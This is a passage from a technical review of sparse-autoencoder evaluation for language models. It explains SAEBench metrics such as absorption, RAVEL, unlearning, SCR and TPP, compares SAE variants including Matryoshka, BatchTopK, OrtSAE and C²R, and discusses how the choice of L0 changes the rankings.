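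The original measure of absorption also required that ablating the absorbing latent (setting it to zero) make the model worse at spelling. SAEBench drops this requirement because it fails in later layers, where the model has already moved the information about the letter to another token and ablating a latent at the original token has no effect. The new measure works at any layer, but it no longer tests whether the model uses what the latent has absorbed.

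### RAVEL and unlearning

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether an SAE can be used to change one fact about an entity without changing the others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. SAEBench uses facts about cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). It keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate, since an edit can't be tested on a fact the model doesn't already get right.

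To change the country, the evaluator encodes "Paris" and "Tokyo" and copies some latents from one to the other:

z_new = (1 − m) × z_Paris + m × z_Tokyo

Here m is a mask with one entry per latent. An entry of 1 takes the latent's value from Tokyo, and an entry of 0 keeps its value from Paris. The mask is trained on 7,000 examples, half for changing the country and half for leaving the other attributes alone. Its entries can take values between 0 and 1 at first, but training gradually forces them towards 0 or 1. The decoder turns z_new into an activation, which replaces the real one at the last token of the city's name, and the model then completes the prompt.

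The cause score is how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is how often the other attributes stay the same. On 3,000 test examples,

disentangle = (cause + isolation) / 2

The score is the average of a cause score and an isolation score. In Chanin's results for one Gemma Scope SAE, these were 0.676 and 0.736, which average to 0.706. It helps to look at the two parts separately because, with a perfect reconstruction, an edit that did nothing would still score about 0.5, from a cause score of 0 and an isolation score near 1. At the upper end, Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a method that learns its own directions for the task instead of using an SAE's.

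The evaluator chooses the entities, the attributes and how to train the mask. The mask can include any number of latents, so a high score doesn't mean that a concept is represented by only one or two of them.

Unlearning is a similar test applied to a whole subject. The evaluator finds latents that fire often on text about one area of biology but rarely on ordinary text, and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on that subject and on unrelated ones, such as geography and US history. To exclude lucky guesses, the evaluator counts only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in every ordering of the options.

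The procedure has three settings: how rarely a latent must fire on ordinary text, how many latents to edit, and how strongly to edit them. The evaluator tries 16 combinations, discards any that bring accuracy on the unrelated questions below 99%, and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy on the target subject. Lower accuracy means a better score. Each SAE's score is the best of up to 16 attempts, so chance can inflate it. The range of subjects is also narrow, because Gemma-2-2B knew the material in only one of the existing test sets well enough for unlearning to be tested.

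### Spurious correlation removal

RAVEL and unlearning can succeed by changing a few influential latents, even if many others carry the same concept. Setting latents to zero is a harder test of whether the evaluator has found every latent that carries the concept, because any that are missed keep part of it in place. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) bases two scores on this idea, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

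SCR automates SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the latents behind a classifier's decisions and deletes the irrelevant ones. It first creates a biased classifier by training a linear probe to separate professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios. Because gender always matches profession in this sample, the probe can use either or both. SAEBench does this for four pairs of professions and for four pairs of Amazon product categories, with sentiment in place of gender for the Amazon pairs.

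To find the latents for gender, the evaluator trains a second probe on gender itself, with weights w, and gives each latent an attribution score:

attribution = (dᵢ · w) × (mean zᵢ on one gender − mean zᵢ on the other)

Each latent's score is the product of two factors. The first is how far one unit of the latent's activation moves the probe's output. The second is how much more the latent fires on one gender than the other, so a latent that fires equally on both gets 0 even if it strongly affects the probe. The N latents with the largest absolute scores form the set to ablate.

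Ablation normally replaces x with an imperfect reconstruction, which might itself confuse the probe. SCR and TPP prevent this by adding the reconstruction error back. The result is

x̂ − Σ zᵢdᵢ + (x − x̂) = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ

where the sum runs over the N ablated latents. The rest of the SAE cancels out. An SAE that reconstructs badly can therefore do well on both scores, provided that these N latents fire at the right times and have the right directions.

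The final test uses a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, where gender no longer helps. Suppose the biased probe identifies the profession correctly 60% of the time, and an ideal probe, trained on profession without the bias, manages 95%. After ablation, the biased probe reaches 75%. SCR is the share of the gap that ablation closes:

SCR = (after − biased) / (ideal − biased) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43

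A score of 1 means ablation has undone all the damage from the biased training. If ablation makes the probe worse, the score is negative.

The original SHIFT experiment had similar numbers. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* gives accuracies of 63% for the biased probe and 93% for the ideal one. Ablating only ten latents at the model's embedding, the stage before it combines any words, raised accuracy to 85.6%, a score of about 0.75 by the formula above. Latents for single words can evidently remove much of the gender signal in these biographies, so a good score on this task doesn't require a latent for gender in general. However, SAEBench's SAEs are in the middle of the model, where word-level latents may be less important.

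The score depends heavily on how much the biased probe relies on gender. For half the biographies in the balanced set, profession and gender imply different answers, so any answer is right about one and wrong about the other. The probe's accuracies on profession and gender therefore can't average more than 75%. If the probe relies almost entirely on profession, there is little gender bias to remove, and even an excellent SAE can't improve it much.

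Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that probes on Pythia-70M, a very small model, relied mostly on gender, while those on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. For Gemma, they had to reverse the test and ablate profession to improve the classification of gender. The best result for professors and nurses raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% and lowered it on profession from 86% to 65%. The balance also depended on batch size, and probes trained with large batches learned hardly anything about gender. SAEBench now sets the batch size to 16, and changing it partly changes the task.

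The evaluator also chooses N, the number of latents to ablate. Karvonen and colleagues tested values from 5 to 500 and used 20 in their main results, few enough for a person to check by hand. Chanin calls 10 the canonical value in his audit. Two papers can therefore report different SCR scores for the same SAE because they used different values of N.

### Targeted probe perturbation

Unlike SCR, which needs pairs of labels that a researcher can correlate artificially, TPP works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories. The evaluator trains one probe per class to separate it from a mix of the others, then ablates the N latents with the highest attribution scores for one class, such as "dentist". The sign of the score matters here, because only latents that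 push towards the class are of interest. With a good SAE, the ablation should make the dentist probe fail without affecting the other four.

Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of the probe for class j before ablation, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after ablating the latents for class i. Counting drops in accuracy as positive,

TPP = mean of (Aᵢ − Aᵢᵢ) − mean of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) for j ≠ i

If the target probes lose 0.15 on average and the others lose 0.02, TPP is 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13. The SAEBench paper prints the formula with each difference reversed, which would give −0.13. This must be a mistake, since the paper also says that a high score is good. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which uses the same test to compare SAEs with another method, writes the formula in terms of drops.

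It also points out that TPP is a difference rather than a ratio, so it favors ablations that change the activations more. An SAE whose ablation lowers the target probe's accuracy by 0.15 and the other probes' by 0.02 scores 0.13. Another that lowers the target's by 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged scores only 0.05, although its effect is perfectly selective. A low TPP may therefore mean that the latents are mixed up with other classes, or only that the N ablated latents hold a small part of the concept. The two accuracy drops used to compute the score would distinguish these cases.

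TPP has the same settings as SCR: N, the classes and how the probes are trained. Both scores originally had an optional extra step, in which a language model discarded latents that looked unrelated to the concept. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, and SAEBench omits it to save money. The filter had some value as a safeguard, because without it an untrained SAE with about 9,000 active latents per token scored relatively well on TPP.

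### Which scores depend on the decoder

Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability use only the latents' activations, not the decoder. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder of a 16k Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but was paired with another latent's decoder direction. On a reduced version of the tests, sparse probing fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and sae-probes and automated interpretability stayed at 0.881 and 0.790. SCR with ten latents fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290.

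With a scrambled decoder, the RAVEL score fell well below 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing, because RAVEL, unlike SCR and TPP, does not add the reconstruction error back. The model therefore gets a nonsensical activation and loses the facts it should have kept, so RAVEL also partly tests reconstruction. SAEBench leaves the error out of RAVEL because including it often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02.

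The three encoder-only scores are therefore of little use to a researcher who plans to edit a model and wants to know whether the latents write the right directions. They are more relevant than the other scores to someone who only wants to detect concepts.

Each test in the *SAE Bench* package has its own settings file, with defaults that reproduce the published results. The documentation advises using the same batch size for every SAE in a comparison, because batch size can slightly change some results, such as those that involve training a mask.

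| Score | What it rewards | Part of the SAE tested | What the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Reconstructions that preserve the model's predictions | Encoder and decoder | Text, sequence length, number of sequences |
| Automated interpretability | Latents whose firing a short description predicts | Encoder | Judge model, number of latents, mix of test sequences |
| Sparse probing | Labelled concepts that match one or a few latents | Encoder | k, datasets, how to pool tokens |
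| sae-probes | The same, across 113 tasks | Encoder | k, type of penalty, amount and balance of training data, accuracy measure |
| Absorption | First-letter latents without hidden exceptions | Encoder and decoder | Threshold for splitting, which latents count as absorbing |
| RAVEL | Changing one attribute and keeping the others | Encoder and decoder | Entities, attributes, training of the mask |
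| Unlearning | Losing one subject and keeping the others | Encoder and decoder | Subjects, choice and number of latents, strength of the edit |
| SCR | Removing a misleading cue by ablating N latents | Encoder and decoder | N, class pairs, training of the probes |
| TPP | Damaging one class's probe and sparing the rest | Encoder and decoder | N, classes, training of the probes |

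## Which variant wins on which score

At an L0 of about 40 to 200, the range most researchers use, Matryoshka SAEs lead on five of SAEBench's eight scores and BatchTopK leads on reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues base this ranking on 65k-latent SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, because the variants are harder to tell apart in smaller dictionaries. The order changes at higher L0 and on Pythia-160M.

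### The SAEBench ranking

| Score | Leader | Other variants | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK, at L0 below 100 | TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal, ReLU, in that order | Clear below 100; small above, except that P-anneal and ReLU stay behind |
| Automated interpretability | None singled out | | |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | Matryoshka | | All scores in a narrow band |
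| Absorption | Matryoshka | P-anneal ahead of Gated; ReLU last | 30–40% |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU last | No figure given |
| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU last | 30–40% |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU last | No figure given |
| Unlearning | None singled out | ReLU about level with the others | |

Matryoshka ranks fifth of the seven variants at low L0 on reconstruction alone. The order of Gated and P-anneal also depends on the metric, because Gated recovers more of the model's loss but P-anneal shows less absorption.

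Karvonen and colleagues do not say whether their margins of 30 to 40% are percentage points or percentages of the rivals' scores, and the two can differ widely. In the paper that introduced Matryoshka SAEs, Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption of 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK at an L0 of 40. SAEBench plots one minus absorption, so these become 0.95 and 0.51. The gap is large by any of these measures: 44 points, 86% of BatchTopK's score, or a 90% reduction in absorption.

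The lead on sparse probing means much less, because Karvonen and colleagues found that scores barely differed across variants, dictionary sizes or sparsity levels. Every SAE did score well above the 0.65 of a probe that reads the model's activations directly. They also cite Gao and colleagues, who had warned that their own probing score was noisy even with 61 datasets.

"Five of eight" also counts some evidence more than once. SCR and TPP choose latents in much the same way, and both share their two text datasets with sparse probing. An SAE with one clean latent for "dentist" will therefore tend to do well on several of these tests. RAVEL is more independent because it uses different data and is scored on the text the language model goes on to write. On SCR and TPP, the variants kept their relative positions when the number of ablated latents (N) ranged from 5 to 50, but not when it was 500.

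Automated interpretability has failed to separate variants in the past. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which most variants scored about the same and all beat ReLU.

### What the BatchTopK and Matryoshka papers claimed

BatchTopK's reputation is based on its reconstruction results. In the paper that introduced it, Bussmann and colleagues compared it with TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. They measured squared error and how much the language model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces its activations. BatchTopK beat TopK on both measures in both models, and it beat JumpReLU on both measures in GPT-2 Small.

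In Bussmann and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at 16 and did worse at 32 and 64. SAEBench, which also tested layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, later put BatchTopK ahead of JumpReLU on loss recovered at all L0 values below 100. The two experiments differed in dictionary size (16k and 65k latents), training text and number of training tokens, and any of these might explain the different results at 32 and 64. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability, but they expected BatchTopK to match TopK because the designs are similar.

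In the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues compared their SAEs with the six older variants in the SAEBench grid, training them all on the same data in the same order. They claimed better results than all six on SCR and TPP, and less absorption and splitting. At an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE used one latent per first letter on average, while a BatchTopK SAE used three. On sparse probing, Matryoshka beat all six only at low L0, though it beat BatchTopK at every L0. Its latents were about as easy to describe as BatchTopK's.

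Meta-SAEs can test whether latents are blends of simpler parts. A meta-SAE is a small SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. If it can rebuild those directions from a few shared components, the original latents overlap. For dictionaries of about 37,000 latents, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions and 42% in Matryoshka's. Matryoshka's latents therefore overlap less, but the improvement is much smaller than the one for absorption.

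In the same paper, however, Matryoshka showed no clear advantage on a model trained to play chess, where the true features are known, and did slightly worse than other variants at high L0. The team also tested a version that stops the errors of longer prefixes from influencing how the shorter ones learn. At low L0 it had even less absorption than the standard Matryoshka SAE, but it did worse on loss recovered, sparse probing and SCR, so they dropped it. If the paper had reported only absorption, it could have presented this version as the winner.

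Bussmann and colleagues chose among several such versions by their SAEBench scores, on the same layer of the same model as the final comparison. This probably inflates the chosen design's scores a little, but it can't account for a difference as large as 0.05 against 0.49. Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both this paper and SAEBench, and the two papers use the same baseline SAEs, so their agreement is not an independent replication.

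### Newer variants

#### OrtSAE

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) starts from BatchTopK and adds a penalty on decoder directions that point in similar directions. In the earlier example, a pig latent that has fully absorbed "mammal" writes g + m, while the mammal latent writes m, so their cosine similarity is about 0.71. Without absorption, the two directions are at right angles and their similarity is 0. The penalty is the square of each latent's highest similarity to any other latent, averaged over latents. In this example, it is about 0.5 with full absorption and 0 without.

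A dictionary of 65,536 latents has more than two billion pairs, too many to check at every training step. Korznikov and colleagues therefore shuffle the latents into eight random groups at each step and compare only latents in the same group. This adds little to the training time, and any given pair is compared about once every eight steps.

The OrtSAE paper reports results for SAEs trained at eight L0 values from 25 to 130. Compared with "traditional SAEs", a group that excludes Matryoshka, it reports 65% less absorption and 15% less composition (the merging of separate features, such as "red" and "square", into one latent) at an L0 of 70, a 6% gain on SCR, and no loss on the other tasks. The paper also compares OrtSAE with Matryoshka and describes the two as similar on absorption and composition, with OrtSAE explaining about 2% more variance.

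#### C²R

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cross-sample Consistency Regularization, or C²R. The paper argues that absorption arises because ordinary sparsity penalties treat each token separately. Its penalty instead takes the square root of the sum of each latent's squared activations over a whole batch.

For example, a batch might contain one pig token and four tokens for other mammals, with every decoder direction of length one. Without absorption, the mammal latent fires at 1 on all five tokens, and the pig latent fires at 1 on the pig token. With full absorption, the mammal latent fires only on the four other mammals, and the pig latent fires at √2 on the pig token.

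| | Sum of activations (L1) | Sum of the two lengths |
|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 5 + 1 = 6 | √5 + 1 ≈ 3.24 |
| Full absorption | 4 + √2 ≈ 5.41 | √4 + √2 ≈ 3.41 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty but raises the sum of lengths. Penalizing that sum for every pair of latents would also merge unrelated ones. C²R therefore pairs each latent with its nearest neighbor and multiplies the pair's sum by the square of their cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles.

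The sum of lengths is not always lowest at zero absorption. In this example it falls to 3.16 by the time the pig latent has absorbed a third of the mammal feature, then rises. Jin and colleagues state the condition under which more absorption raises the sum, and found it held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they examined. Most exceptions involved little absorption. The cosine factor also helps here, because it makes the penalty exactly zero for a pair with no overlap.

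They claim that C²R has the lowest absorption and splitting among methods with high reconstruction fidelity, "i.e., excluding Matryoshka SAEs". They also report that it does not harm reconstruction, interpretability or RAVEL scores.

#### Rational SAE

Both of those designs aim to reduce absorption. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) try to improve reconstruction instead. They replace the rule σ with a ratio of two polynomials with trained coefficients, which adds 20 parameters to the SAE in total. They start from a released ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK SAE, set the polynomials to approximate its rule, and fine-tune all the parameters while holding L0 at its original value.

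The gains are large for ReLU and small for the others. In the paper's main results, on Gemma-2-2B, squared error fell by 69% for a ReLU SAE, 5% for TopK and 1% for JumpReLU. Those three SAEs have L0 values of 640 or more, far above the usual range. In a control on Pythia-160M, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned a ReLU SAE in the same way but kept the rule fixed. This gave only 7% of the improvement in squared error, so the new rule accounts for most of it. The trained curve developed a jump near zero, much like the one built into JumpReLU, so much of the gain probably comes from correcting the shrinkage that newer variants had already fixed.

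Yin and colleagues checked the quality of the latents once, using a probe on Pythia-160M that scored 93.71% with the new SAE and 93.69% with the original. The probe read the entire dictionary, so the result shows that the latents together still contain the information, but not that any single latent matches a concept.

#### Reweighted Matryoshka

In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues evaluated their reweighted Matryoshka SAEs mainly with SAEBench's default settings, focusing on absorption and on sparse probing with one latent. Neither score measures hedging directly, so they can reflect only part of what the new weights are meant to achieve.

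### What each paper measured

The four papers in the next table use different scores, compare against different SAE variants and have different error bars. "Reconstruction" includes any measure of how well the SAE preserves the model's activations or predictions.

| | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R | Rational SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench scores reported | Reconstruction, interpretability, sparse probing, absorption, SCR, TPP | The same six and RAVEL | Reconstruction, interpretability, absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP | Reconstruction, with one probing check |
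| Omitted | RAVEL, unlearning | Unlearning | Sparse probing, unlearning | Interpretability, absorption, RAVEL, unlearning, SCR, TPP |
| Baselines | ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, P-anneal | ReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka | TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, OrtSAE | The ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs it starts from |
| L0 | 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 | 25 to 130, in steps of 15 | 60, 80, 100, 120 | From about 20 to over 1,000 |
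| Dictionary size | 4k, 16k, 65k | 65k | 65k | 4k to 65k |
| Models for the scores | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B |
| Seeds and error bars | One SAE per L0 | Main figures without a range | Five training seeds at L0 100, with 95% intervals; no range for SCR or TPP | Three fine-tuning seeds per starting SAE, with standard deviations |

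None of the four includes unlearning results. The error bars for the Rational SAE reflect variation from fine-tuning, not variation among SAEs trained from scratch, because each set of three runs starts from the same released SAE.

### How the choice of rivals changes the winner

Jin and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they trained all the main competitors themselves on the same text. The next table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 100. The first four rows are averages over five training runs. The KL score measures how closely the model's predictions with the reconstruction match its original ones, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. Composition here is the average cosine similarity between each latent's direction and that of its nearest neighbor.

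| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score (higher is better) | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| Interpretability (higher is better) | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.931 |
| Composition (lower is better) | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| SCR (higher is better) | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.086 | 0.105 |
| TPP (higher is better) | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.023 |

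These numbers support SAEBench's main finding. A separate team trained Matryoshka SAEs on different text and again found large leads over BatchTopK on absorption, SCR and TPP. TopK, which the table leaves out, also scored far below Matryoshka, with 0.048 on SCR and 0.004 on TPP.

In this experiment, C²R has the best feature composition, but Matryoshka does better on absorption. Its absorption is a little over half of C²R's, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. Yet Jin and colleagues write of this experiment that C²R "consistently achieves the best feature composition and absorption". They make the same claim for Llama-3-8B, where absorption is 0.041 for C²R and 0.035 for Matryoshka. They report both methods in six setups, which include other layers, models and training texts, and Matryoshka has less absorption in five. The exception is Qwen3-8B, where all four methods are below 0.01.

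The narrower claim excludes Matryoshka for its poorer reconstruction, so it depends on the cutoff for high fidelity. At layer 12, the KL scores of Matryoshka and C²R differ by only 0.003. At layer 20 of the same model, both score 0.973, slightly above BatchTopK, and Matryoshka still has the least absorption, so there is no good reason to exclude it there.

Doubling the strength of C²R's penalty did not make it match Matryoshka. When Jin and colleagues tried this, absorption fell to 0.043 but the KL score dropped to 0.952, and both figures are worse than Matryoshka's. They did not test the version of Matryoshka that gives short prefixes less weight. That version has more absorption but preserves predictions about as well as BatchTopK, so it would have been the natural comparison in a group chosen for fidelity.

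C²R is still a useful compromise. At layer 12, it reduces absorption about four-fifths as much as Matryoshka does, with no measured loss of fidelity. Its SCR score is close to Matryoshka's, as Jin and colleagues say, but its TPP score is only about 60% as high, which is hard to call comparable.

OrtSAE's gains also shrink once Matryoshka is included. Its absorption is half of BatchTopK's but more than twice Matryoshka's. On SCR it scores five points higher than BatchTopK, close to the 6% that Korznikov and colleagues reported, if their figure is in points. They also list better SCR results than other SAE architectures among their contributions, but Matryoshka scores higher in this comparison.

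The low scores of OrtSAE and C²R in the composition row are weak evidence that their latents match the model's features better. OrtSAE's penalty acts directly on the similarity between neighboring directions, and C²R's penalty also pushes such directions apart, so the low scores show that the training did what it was designed to do. The evidence is weaker still because Matryoshka beats both on absorption with a higher composition score.

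Yin and colleagues did not compare the Rational SAE with BatchTopK, which has the best reconstruction score at low L0. On Pythia-160M, at L0 values of about 40 and 80, an upgraded ReLU SAE closed about 80% of the gap in squared error between the original ReLU SAE and an ordinary TopK SAE, so the TopK SAE still had lower error.

The main claims for OrtSAE, C²R, the Rational SAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka all depend on the choice of competitors or score. Adding or swapping a single competitor changes the winner for the first three. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the winner changes with the score: JumpReLU beats BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B when they are scored on the model's predictions instead of squared error, and BatchTopK beats Matryoshka on reconstruction. Matryoshka's lead on absorption, SCR and TPP is the most robust of these results. It has held at the usual L0 values on Gemma-2-2B against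 every rival in these comparisons, and a second team also found it.

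## How sparsity, dictionary size and training settings change the ranking

Matryoshka leads in SAEBench among SAEs with 65k latents and L0 values of about 40 to 200, all trained with the same recipe. The size of its lead depends on these settings, and the lead often disappears at higher L0.

### How the scores change with L0

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with L0 values from 20 to about 1,000, a much wider range than most studies cover. Raising L0 improves some scores and worsens others:

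| Score | Effect of a higher L0 |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Improves |
| Absorption | Improves (less absorption) |
| RAVEL | Improves, with the best scores above 400 |
| TPP | Improves, with the best scores above 400 and the strongest trend |
| Automated interpretability | Often worsens |
| SCR | Sometimes best at moderate L0 |
| Sparse probing | Sometimes best at moderate L0, within a narrow band |
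| Unlearning | No trend described |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is reasonable for someone who wants one SAE for several purposes. It is less useful for ranking designs, because the order of the variants also changes with L0. Above 200, Matryoshka is often no longer ahead on the scores it otherwise leads. The best one-latent probing scores in the 65k suite come from ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, although ReLU does worst on several other scores. Between 100 and 500, most of the gaps in reconstruction nearly close. A team could therefore make its design look better by choosing which L0 to report.

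Matryoshka may lose its lead at high L0 because ordinary SAEs gain less from absorption there. Suppose a TopK SAE turns off its "mammal" latent on the word "pig" and uses the freed slot for another latent. With k = 20, that extra latent may improve the reconstruction a lot. With k = 320, the SAE already uses the 319 most helpful latents, so one more adds very little. Matryoshka's nested losses therefore have less absorption to prevent at high L0, but they still make reconstruction somewhat worse.

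Karvonen and colleagues did not expect TPP and RAVEL scores to be best at an L0 above 400. They hypothesize that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in one latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. SCR counts against this, because it picks latents in much the same way as TPP but doesn't show the same trend. RAVEL scores can also rise just because the SAE reconstructs better, since RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error. Even an untrained SAE with thousands of active latents did relatively well on TPP, so a high TPP score at high L0 is weak evidence of clean latents.

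### Comparing variants at the same L0

Since so many scores depend on L0, comparing variants with different L0 values can be misleading. Suppose a score rises by 0.10 each time L0 doubles, regardless of the variant. A team aims for an L0 of 40 with both BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but the JumpReLU SAE ends up at 60. It will score about 0.06 higher for that reason alone.

SAEBench's chart of scores by dictionary size averages each variant over all its SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. The variants' L0 values are spread differently within that range, so Karvonen and colleagues advise readers to use the chart to see how scores change with dictionary size, not to compare variants.

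Variants with a fixed k set L0 directly. In the others, the L0 that a given penalty λ produces depends on the model, the layer and the stage of training, and L0 can respond very unevenly to changes in λ. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on toy data with an average of 11 features present in each sample. A wide range of λ values gave an L0 close to 11, so a researcher who wanted an L0 of 5 would have had to raise λ far more than expected.

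For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a controller that adjusts the penalty during training, much as a thermostat adjusts heating. It multiplies λ by a number m, which starts at 1. After every batch, it updates a running average of L0 and compares this with the target. If L0 is too high, it raises m, and if L0 is too low, it lowers m. The relative change in m at each step is

0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × |L0 − target| / target)

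The tanh function levels off at 1, so even a large error can't change m by more than 0.03% per step. The factor g is normally 1 but drops to 0.01 when L0 is already moving towards the target, which keeps the controller from overshooting.

With a target L0 of 25 and a current L0 of 30, the relative error is 0.2 and m rises by about 0.029% per step. If L0 stayed at 30, the penalty would be a third higher after 1,000 steps. Once L0 began to fall, m would rise only a hundredth as fast. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the controller to train ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0 values as their BatchTopK SAEs, so that they could compare the designs directly.

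Comparing two variants at the same L0 is fair only if that L0 suits both, and it may not. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the L0 that looked best for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Each variant's whole curve of score against L0, including its best point, is therefore worth reporting alongside the scores at matched L0.

### Does a wrong L0 give wrong features?

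*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) argues that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features present, which it calls the true L0. Most papers instead treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and reconstruction. An SAE with an L0 below the true L0 has to leave out features that are present, and it can reduce the resulting error by mixing them into the latents that do fire.

Their simplest example has two features, f₁ and f₂, with directions at right angles. Only f₁ is present on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%. The true L0 is therefore 1.2, but the SAE can use only one latent per token. The table compares a latent that points along f₁ with one that points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, scaled to length one.

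| Latent | Squared error, f₁ only | Squared error, both present | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong on every token with a feature, but the pure latent misses f₂ completely whenever both features are present. Training minimizes the average error, so it favors the mixed latent. The calculation holds the SAE's other latent fixed at f₂. If that latent can also change, it can learn the sum of both directions, and the error falls to zero without any latent for f₂ alone.

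Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend the argument to any number of features. Start with a perfect TopK SAE and tilt latent i slightly towards feature j, by an amount ε. Let A be the event that latent i fires and feature j is present, but latent j doesn't make the top k. At ε = 0, the slope of the average squared error is

−2 × P(A) × E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. The tilt does some harm on other tokens, but only in proportion to ε², which is negligible for a small tilt. The slope is therefore negative whenever A can happen, and training will move away from the correct answer even if it starts there.

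Chanin and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this with five features, each present 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. They started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8. When one feature was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four each picked up some of that feature. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative amount. This could be a serious problem in language, where most topics rarely occur together. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of Harry Potter.

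The proof alone doesn't predict the negative mixing, because it covers SAEs without bias terms, for which the useful mixing is always positive, even between uncorrelated features. The trained SAEs, however, showed no mixing when the features were uncorrelated. The decoder bias b probably explains the difference. It can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every token, so a latent only needs to correct for cases where the feature is more or less common than usual, and the correlation determines the sign of that correction.

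An L0 that is too high does less damage than one that is too low. In the larger toy model, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. The harm from a low L0 can also persist after L0 is raised. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the right features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. A penalty or controller that makes an SAE too sparse early in training could therefore harm it even if the final L0 is right.

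### What L0 suits a language model?

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. They average the absolute cosine similarity over every pair of latent directions. If many latents contain a little of the same feature, their directions overlap and the average rises. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. In both, the average similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing on the sae-probes tasks was best at around the same L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimated the correct L0 at 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

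If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, most SAEs in the range usually used to compare variants are too sparse, and Matryoshka tends to lose its lead just where L0 becomes correct. That would seriously qualify the SAEBench ranking, but the evidence for an L0 of 200 is not yet strong enough to establish it. In the toy model, the lowest similarity marked the true L0. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the lowest point was somewhere in a long, nearly flat stretch, so they used the bend just before the sharp rise instead. They say the method is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one. Because it averages over more than 500 million pairs of latents, it is suited to detecting mixing that affects nearly every latent, but could easily miss absorption in a few thousand pairs.

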